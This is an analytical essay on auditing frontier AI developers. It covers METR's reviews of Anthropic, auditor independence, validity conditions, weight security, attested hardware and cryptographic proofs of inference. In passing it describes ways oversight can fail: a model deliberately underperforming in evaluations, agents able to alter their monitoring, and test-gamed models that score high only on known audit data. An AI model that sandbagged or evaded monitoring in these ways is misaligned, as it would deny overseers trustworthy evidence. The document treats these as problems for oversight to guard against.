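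METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports before. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. For its March 2026 review of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages not shown to the public, an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

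Two further reviews came out on 5 November 2026. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The second judgment is much closer to a finding on compliance, because crossing a threshold in a safety framework is supposed to trigger action.

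Here too, the private report differed from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both versions were defensible, but only someone who had seen the private one could tell how close the estimate was to two.

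The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much more non-public data. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported its main finding, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

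### Why airlines and nuclear plants accepted audits

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry groups were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that voluntary schemes could also help with frontier AI. The two industries accepted such checks for different reasons.

Airlines gained commercially from IATA's audits, which began in 2003 and are mandatory for its members to pass. An airline that sells seats on a partner's flights wants to know that the partner is safe. Before the common audit, each airline might send its own inspectors to each partner. If ten airlines all sold seats on each other's flights, each would inspect nine partners, for a total of 90 audits. With a common standard and shared reports, ten audits are enough.

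After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American utilities knew that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect plants. The teams include staff from other utilities, and the results stay confidential. Operators worldwide set up a similar association in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster.

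AI developers have some of the same reasons to accept audits. A bank that buys access to a model might accept one good audit in place of its own inspection, and so might other banks. Fear of a shared disaster has also grown. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after a wave of incidents with misbehaving models, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Some developers also base their safeguards partly on what competitors do, so they would benefit from reliable evidence about those competitors.

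The biggest difference between AI developers and the American utilities of 1979 is the need for secrecy. Those utilities mostly had regional monopolies, so an engineer from another company who learned how a plant was run could not use the knowledge to take its customers. If OpenAI's engineers reviewed Anthropic, they would see the information that Anthropic redacted from METR's report to keep it from competitors. AI developers therefore have much better reason to accept independent reviewers than each other's staff. The nuclear and airline schemes also worked alongside government regulators that could shut a plant or ground an airline, and most AI developers do not yet face a regulator with that kind of power.

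### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason not to upset that company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit work and the AI industry. They also call for other ways of paying auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund from which a regulator hired and assigned the auditors, so that an auditor would not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report. Some of Brundage's co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which would probably benefit from more demand for audits, but these proposals would also restrict such organisations.

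Evaluators can depend on a company for more than money. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives.

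Anthropic set out its terms the following month in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over publication and limited redactions to categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. In the assessment of 5 November, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

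METR publicly said that Anthropic's report was inadequate and that the models might have crossed a threshold, which counts against the idea that METR's social ties have made it reluctant to criticize. But outsiders can't see what criticism it may have softened. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't remove those inspectors. Only a law could give METR or any other auditor the same protection from removal.

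### Too few experts and too many boxes

People who can judge a safety test on a frontier model are even scarcer than ICAO's auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract specialist work, and that the field set up a programme to accredit auditors at several levels of skill. Anthropic is working with both SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy. Splitting the work this way makes sense because an accountant can check whether a test was done before release, which leaves the biologist free to judge the test itself.

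When experts are scarce, auditors may rely on checklists because less experienced staff can complete them. Checklists help find skipped steps, but a developer can learn to satisfy them without becoming safer, much as some aviation authorities copied ICAO's questions into their own guidance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and to protect the criteria against gaming. Keeping some tests secret and varying them from year to year would make it harder for companies to prepare, but also for the public to compare results.

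Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, has a more basic worry. She says companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on the available benchmarks only because training taught it to do well on them. She thinks auditing is valuable but fears that people are discussing it before the science is ready.

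Her objection applies much more to some audits than to others. An auditor can establish today whether a developer ran a promised test on the right version of a model. Whether the test would reveal a dangerous model is a scientific question that access to the company's files can't settle. An audit report that presented these two findings separately would be more useful than one that gave a single grade.

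### Findings that expire

Anthropic's risk report described its models as of 15 July 2026, and METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October, 97 days later. An audit of AI can go out of date within weeks, so the annual review that Homewood and colleagues envisage even in their comprehensive package could be misleading for most of the year.

Brundage and colleagues propose attaching validity conditions to each finding. These are the assumptions on which it rests, and the finding lapses automatically when one of them stops being true. Suppose an auditor concludes in March that a developer's internal AI agents pose a low risk. The report might say that this holds only while:

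- the agents run on the model version that the auditor examined;
- they score below a stated level on a test of hacking ability;
- the developer's monitoring covers at least 95% of their work;
- they cannot change the monitoring software.

In May the developer moves the agents to a new model. The March finding then lapses, even if the new model is safe, and the developer can no longer cite it. The auditor does not have to repeat the whole audit. If the monitoring is unchanged, a review of the new model's abilities may be enough.

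METR's October conclusion would need a condition of this kind. The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, so their conclusion would not apply to a much more capable model with the same safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture in depth at set intervals, and carry out extra reviews after major events such as a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor for changes in settings and in how the model behaves for customers. ICAO's continuous monitoring relies more on reports from states.

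Internal use of a model should trigger an audit, just as a release does. Anthropic's August report covered Model 2, an unreleased model that the company has no plans to ship. If only a release triggered an audit, nobody would audit Model 2, although Anthropic's own staff and systems could be exposed to it. An incident can trigger a review only if somebody notices it, and Anthropic did not find the January incident until August.

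The developer will usually be the first to know that a validity condition has failed. It should have to tell the auditor at once, just as a state must notify ICAO when its practice departs from a Standard. If the developer stays silent, automated monitoring may detect a new model version or a changed setting, but it is less likely to detect that a manager has told the safety team to stop reading the alerts.

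Frequent reviews can also become outdated when a developer changes the report under review. In May 2026 METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's February risk report and published two versions of the review, because it expected Anthropic to change the report. METR (2026) promised a third if the changes affected its opinions. This was honest, but readers had to check which version of the review went with which version of the report. A public register that listed each finding, its conditions and whether it was still valid would be easier to use.

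### Auditing the auditors

Audits of states and audits of companies can work together if a public body supervises the companies' auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. An international organisation like the one Trager and colleagues propose could then examine how well each state ran this system.

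Suppose a country has five frontier developers, and an accredited auditor examines each of them every year and after any major change. The national body repeats one of the five audits in full with its own experts and rechecks a few controls at the other four developers. If it finds that an auditor passed a developer that had skipped a test, it makes the developer run the test, reopens the auditor's other recent work and decides whether to withdraw the accreditation.

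The international auditors would look at the national body's records of this work. They could ask how it chose which audit to repeat, whether its staff were competent, and what it did when its result differed from the auditor's. They would need far less information about the models than the company's auditor did, so the developers' secrets would mostly stay in their home countries. But each layer of reviewers sees less than the one below it, and a false record that fooled both the auditor and the national body would probably fool the international team too.

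The national body must also keep enough expertise to disagree with the auditors. A regulator that accredited AI auditors and then accepted their reports without reading them would repeat the FAA's mistake with Boeing. The United States risks a similar mistake in the short term, because it has no federal regulator to check the external auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire.

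## Checking compliance without exposing model weights

A developer's auditor sees more of a model than any other outsider in the oversight chain, so it is also the outsider most likely to leak the model. How much the auditor could leak depends on what it is checking. It needs only a signed document to confirm that a manager approved a release, but it may need to retrain the model to find out what malicious users could do with it.

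### Which questions need the model

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and lets evaluators retrain the model on their own data. White-box access gives evaluators a full view of the model's internal calculations and more freedom to retrain it.

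The table sorts typical audit questions by the access they need.

| Question | What the auditor needs | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Did a named manager approve the release after seeing the test result? | Records and interviews | Business plans |
| Who can copy the weights, and would anyone notice? | Access lists, logs and a trial break-in | A map of the developer's defences |
| Does the model help people build biological weapons? | Black-box access, ideally also to a version without safeguards | Dangerous answers |
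| Does the model have abilities that ordinary prompts miss? | Grey-box or white-box access | The model's design and, in the worst case, its weights |
| Do customers get the model that the developer tested? | A fingerprint of the weights, computed where they are stored | Almost nothing |

Only the question about hidden abilities requires looking inside the model. A model that does not explain how to make a toxin may be unable to, or it may have been trained to refuse. Retraining helps tell these cases apart because it can bring out abilities that safety training hides.

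A compliance auditor needs this depth of access less often than an evaluator. If a developer promises a retraining test in its safety framework, the auditor can check the developer's record of the test. Repeating the test is worthwhile when the auditor doubts the record or the people who made it.

Even a white-box test does not require the auditor to have a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that the weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through an interface. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, since an evaluator who sees enough of a model's internal numbers can work out parts of its design. An auditor would want its own copy mainly if it did not trust the developer, because whoever controls the computer can interfere with the test.

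### What an extra copy would risk

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute the modified model widely. The thief would need only one copy and would look for the least protected one.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) set out the usual five-level scale of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the American research institute RAND. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 3 deals with criminal syndicates and insiders, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. A developer at level 5 "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations" by the world's most capable hackers, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in a summary also titled *Securing AI Model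 Weights*.

OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to two people quoted anonymously by the Financial Times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, explains that level 3 keeps out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. If that is right, a determined government may be able to get the weights without a careless auditor. But an auditor at level 2 with its own copy would expose the weights to criminals whom the developer can keep out.

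Extra copies of the weights add risk even if every auditor is as careful as the developer. Suppose each copy has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. A developer that keeps the only copy faces a 2% risk. If it gives copies to five auditors, the chance that at least one of the six is stolen is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%.

Auditors can also leak secrets they remember, which a ban on copying files would not prevent. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the know-how that improves AI systems, some of which a visitor could pick up from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

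### Bringing the auditors to the weights

The simplest protection is to have auditors work in the developer's offices, on its computers. The developer can give them accounts that expire, limit each person to the files the task requires, and log what they open. Confidentiality agreements add a legal penalty for leaks. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using "clean teams," a practice from company mergers in which a few people see the most sensitive material and stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. In an audit, two specialists might examine the training method and tell their colleagues only whether it matches the developer's description.

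Checking compliance this way mainly requires time and money for salaries. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000–$600,000 for a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months, and several million dollars a year for the deepest audits, with continuous access. The developer must also spare staff to supervise the auditors and answer their questions. Some developers have kept visits short. The EU code of practice treats at least 20 business days as adequate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. An auditor with a week can run existing tests but has little time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

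Export controls may also forbid the developer from showing foreign auditors some of the material. That is another argument for leaving this work to the home country, as Trager and colleagues propose.

Auditors who test a model on the developer's computers must trust the developer about which model they are testing. A dishonest developer could connect them to a more cautious model than the one it sells. It could also record their questions and train its next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer can neither watch nor influence, which is hard to arrange on the developer's own computers.

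### Hardware that reports what it ran

Some processors can seal off part of a computer, called a trusted execution environment, so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. Data stays encrypted in memory, and the chip signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software it loaded. An auditor can check the signature against the chip maker's public key. The developer could then load its weights and the auditor could load its questions without either seeing what the other had supplied.

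Sealing the computer slows it down, and several teams have measured the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with the protection on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, made a similar comparison at Mozilla on an older chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) covers ordinary processors as well as graphics chips (GPUs), which do most AI work. Model sizes in the table are in parameters, another word for weights.

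| Measurement | Task and model size | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Running a model, 229 billion | Four or eight Nvidia B200 GPUs | About 1.5–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training models, 41 and 43 billion | Eight Nvidia B200 GPUs | 10–13% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | Running models, 7 and 30 billion | One Nvidia H100 GPU | 15% and 17% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Running models, 7 to 70 billion | Intel processors without a GPU | Under 10% |

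The B200 results are the most relevant to frontier models because they come from newer chips and the largest model. However, they depend on well-chosen settings, and Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 30–40% with poor ones. Both work at Confidential.ai, a company that may have an interest in low figures. But even a 17% loss hardly matters for a test that lasts a few days. It would matter more if a developer had to serve all its customers this way, because the developer would need about a fifth more chips for the same output.

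None of this shows that the hardware is secure. Asad and Grunseid assumed it was and measured only the overhead. The auditor and the developer must both trust the chip maker, and they must also consider who has physical access to the machine. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker with such access can extract secrets from this kind of hardware.

This makes it hard to decide where to put the machine. If it is in the developer's building, the developer could tamper with it to read the test questions or perhaps forge a result, while an auditor who housed it could try to extract the weights. A guarded data centre that neither controls would be a reasonable compromise, but the encrypted weights would then have to leave the developer's premises.

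### One test from start to finish

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines secure hardware with cryptographic fingerprints of the weights. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a different one. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights.

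Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that scores 20% or more on a test of 500 questions about biological weapons. With invented numbers, the procedure would run like this:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the questions and the marking software, and keep the questions secret.
2. The developer finishes the model and registers its fingerprint, which begins 7c1f.
3. A secure machine starts up with software that anyone can inspect. Its chip signs a statement of what it has loaded, and both parties check the signature.
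4. The developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the test, each encrypted so that only the sealed part of the machine can read them.
5. The machine calculates the fingerprints of the model and the test, runs the test and releases only the total. The model gets 60 questions right, or 12%.
6. The chip signs a statement that model 7c1f scored 12% on this test, and the machine adds the statement to a public log.
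7. After the release, the secure machines that serve customers calculate the fingerprint again before they start. If it still begins 7c1f and matches the rest of the logged string, the model runs. If the developer has retrained the model, the fingerprint differs and the machine refuses to load it.

Customers can then check that they are using the tested model, although neither they nor the auditor have seen a single weight.

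Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Their secure machine had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At the prices they give, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. That amount would be negligible in a $300,000 audit. The main limit was memory, because a frontier model would not have fitted on the machine.

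Newer GPUs with built-in protection remove much of this limit. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried such a system on Nvidia H100 chips, though only with small models that were not in commercial use.

To fit the model into memory, Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress it by storing each weight less precisely. The compressed version answered 51.4% of one test's questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU. Compression caused part of that gap. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, the audit might have understated it. A secure machine can compress the model and certify that the two fingerprints belong to the full model and its compressed version, but someone still has to judge whether a result for the compressed version applies to the full one.

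### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

The signed statement proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was any good. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) showed that a developer who knows the test data in advance can build a model that scores over 99% in the audit and under 30% on new data of the same kind. That is why the developer in the example registers the fingerprint before the test and never sees the questions.

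A model might also deliberately underperform in evaluations, as Schnabl and colleagues mention, and a secure machine would still sign the misleading score. Detecting this may require a white-box test or retraining, which the auditor would have to include in the agreed software.

The fingerprint also does not cover the instructions, tools and filters that developers add to a model, which change what it can do and what it will refuse. When Anthropic left its biological weapons filters off for contractors, the fingerprint of the model's weights would have stayed the same. The secure machine could fingerprint the filters too, but developers change them often, and each change would require at least a short new test.

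The largest gap is models that developers never submit for audit. A developer could have one model properly audited and train a more dangerous one on other computers. To detect this, auditors would need an account of all the computing power the company used and a way to check it against the company's chips or electricity bills. Interviews and whistleblower protection also help, because a large hidden project needs staff who could report it.

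### Proofs that do not depend on a chip maker

A developer that does not want to rely on secure hardware can use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof would show that the model with a registered fingerprint produced a given answer to a given question. The developer constructs the proof, and the auditor can check it within seconds on an ordinary computer.

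Most of a model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each number in the result is a long sum. In the sumcheck procedure, the developer claims a total and the auditor tests the claim in rounds. In each round, the auditor picks a random number and the developer has to give a consistent answer, which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a billion terms (2³⁰) takes 30 rounds, and a developer who lied about the total would almost certainly contradict itself. Other techniques handle the steps that are not sums.

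The developer must do all this for every intermediate number in the calculation, so proofs take a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one GPU takes 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed a text of 2,048 tokens. Proving that the model processed 500 questions of that length would take one GPU 4.6 days, or 100 GPUs a little over an hour. That is practical for an audit of a small model, but not for every reply to customers.

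Speed also varies widely between systems. Xia and colleagues list a figure of 53 tokens per second from the vendor Attestable for a model with 31 billion parameters. This is about 20 times as fast as the 13-billion-parameter result, but the two systems ran on different chips, so the results are not directly comparable.

Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of a light form of retraining takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a developer would need about 250 years on the same chips to prove a three-month training run.

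*zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents an alternative that takes less computation. It proves how well the finished model performs on inputs that the auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds for 512 tokens. The developer must first lock in the weights mathematically, which took 124–142 seconds per billion parameters. If that rate held for a model with a trillion parameters, this step would take 34–39 hours, which is a tolerable delay before a major release.

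Sampling takes even less computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof for a model with 7 billion parameters, which took 388 seconds, with a check of only some of the model's internal values. The developer needed 5.8 milliseconds to lock in a record of the calculation, and checking a sample took about 12 milliseconds. An auditor who samples may miss a small deviation, but a developer that regularly substituted another model would be at high risk of getting caught.

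In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a fingerprint of its model, records about one kilobyte of data per token and submits to random audits. A service producing a trillion tokens a day would add about a petabyte of records daily, though it could delete them after a fixed period. Some checks of this kind rerun the model on the recorded text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cautions that a match shows only that the model could have produced the text, not that it did.

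If a provider offers no inside access, an auditor can still look for signs that it has substituted one model for another. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a way to check a model's identity from the reasoning summaries shown to users.

For a frontier developer today, secure hardware is the most practical of these methods, since it slows the model by only a few per cent and already works with large models. Zero-knowledge proofs make sense for a few important results, or between countries that do not trust each other's chips. These proofs have the same limits as a signed test result, because even a perfect proof about one model is not evidence about another.

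### Managed access in arms inspections

Arms inspectors have to check a site without learning how to build a weapon or copy an industrial process. They do this through managed access, which lets the inspected state hide some things as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may also limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals that the convention controls. If it refuses full access to part of the site, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the evidence that these rules work comes mainly from exercises.

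The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar rule for states that accept its Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. A state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build nuclear weapons. But the arrangements must still let the agency do the work needed to give credible assurance that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities at the site.

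An AI audit could use the same principle. If a developer refuses to reveal its training data, it should offer another way to answer the auditor's question, such as a search that the auditor writes and the developer runs under supervision. If the developer offers no alternative and has no good reason for not doing so, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion. ICAO's auditors do much the same when a state has no evidence to show.

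British and Norwegian researchers built a device even closer to the secure machine in the worked example, an "information barrier" meant for inspecting nuclear warheads. It measures the radiation from a sealed container and uses lights to show whether the contents meet agreed criteria, without displaying the measurements. The host has to trust that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector that nobody has rigged it.

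One way to build that trust is to make several identical devices, use one chosen at random and let the inspectors take another apart. Auditors could do the same with AI hardware, and Brundage and colleagues include destructive testing of sample chips in their most demanding type of audit. Random selection would make it risky for a developer to tamper with only some machines, but it would not reveal a flaw the chip maker had built into all of them.

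### Who may read the findings

ICAO keeps the results of its security audits from the public because they could help attackers. These audits, which began in 2002, examine how well states protect airports and aircraft from attack. A report that an airport doesn't screen its night staff, for example, would be as useful to an attacker as to the government. Only the audited state gets the full findings, which it may share with other governments. If ICAO finds a significant security concern, it alerts all its members.

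This secrecy is tolerable in aviation because other governments can act on what they learn, for example by rescreening passengers who arrive from a poorly protected airport. Users of an AI model have no one to act for them in this way unless their government has a capable regulator. The public therefore needs to learn more from AI audits than it does from ICAO's security audits.

Most findings about compliance can be made public without helping anyone steal the model weights. For example, a finding that the developer released the model without the promised test reveals nothing about the weights. But details of a weakness that the developer has not yet repaired could help a thief. The table shows one way to divide the findings.

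| Reader | Whether the developer kept each promise | Evidence and methods | Unrepaired security weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National regulator | Yes | Yes, in a secure room | Yes |
| International auditors of the regulator | Yes | A sample, without training methods | Only that they exist |
| Public | Yes | A description of what the auditor could see | After repair or a fixed deadline |

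Without a deadline, such as the 90 days ICAO gave Russia before publicly red-flagging it, a developer could keep a weakness secret by never fixing it. The reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 became public because people talked to a newspaper, which is a poor substitute for a disclosure rule.

Existing rules on AI leave developers more discretion. California's law lets them redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Under the EU code, developers should publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce risks, leaving out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. In both cases, the developer initially decides what to remove. An auditor who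 has read the full version should be free to say publicly whether a redaction hides something important, as METR is now allowed to do at Anthropic.

Readers of a redacted report still don't know whether the developer misled the auditor. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. The statement is useful if true, but neither METR nor the public could verify it without seeing those results.

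Signed test results in a public log are better because anyone can check the signatures. Chips can't sign evidence such as interviews and minutes, so outsiders have to rely on a regulator to repeat part of the audit, preferably a part it picks at random after the auditor has finished. The audit report should also list what the auditor asked for and didn't get. A developer could still deceive both the auditor and the regulator, but it would have to prepare false records for everything they might examine.

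### When anyone can download the weights

Some developers publish their weights. Chinese companies in particular have embraced open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Once the weights are public, nobody needs to protect them from an auditor. Any competent researcher can examine the model's internals, retrain it and publish the results without the developer's permission. Fingerprints are also easier to use, because anyone can download the file and check that it matches the model the developer says it tested. Luck and colleagues note that even cryptographic proofs require less computation, since they no longer have to hide the weights.

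But outsiders can do all this only after the release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. An audit that could stop a dangerous release has to take place while the weights are still secret, with the same precautions as for any other model. It should also be stricter than an audit of a closed model, where the auditor can assume that the developer's filters will stay in place and can require a new test when they change. Users of an open model can remove the filters and retrain the model to drop its refusals, so the auditor should test what the model can do after such changes.

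A matching fingerprint is also less informative for an open model, because it can show that a particular company runs the original version but not what thousands of other users have done with their copies. Published weights also don't show whether the developer ran its promised tests before the release or who approved the release. To find that out, an auditor still needs access to the developer's records and staff.
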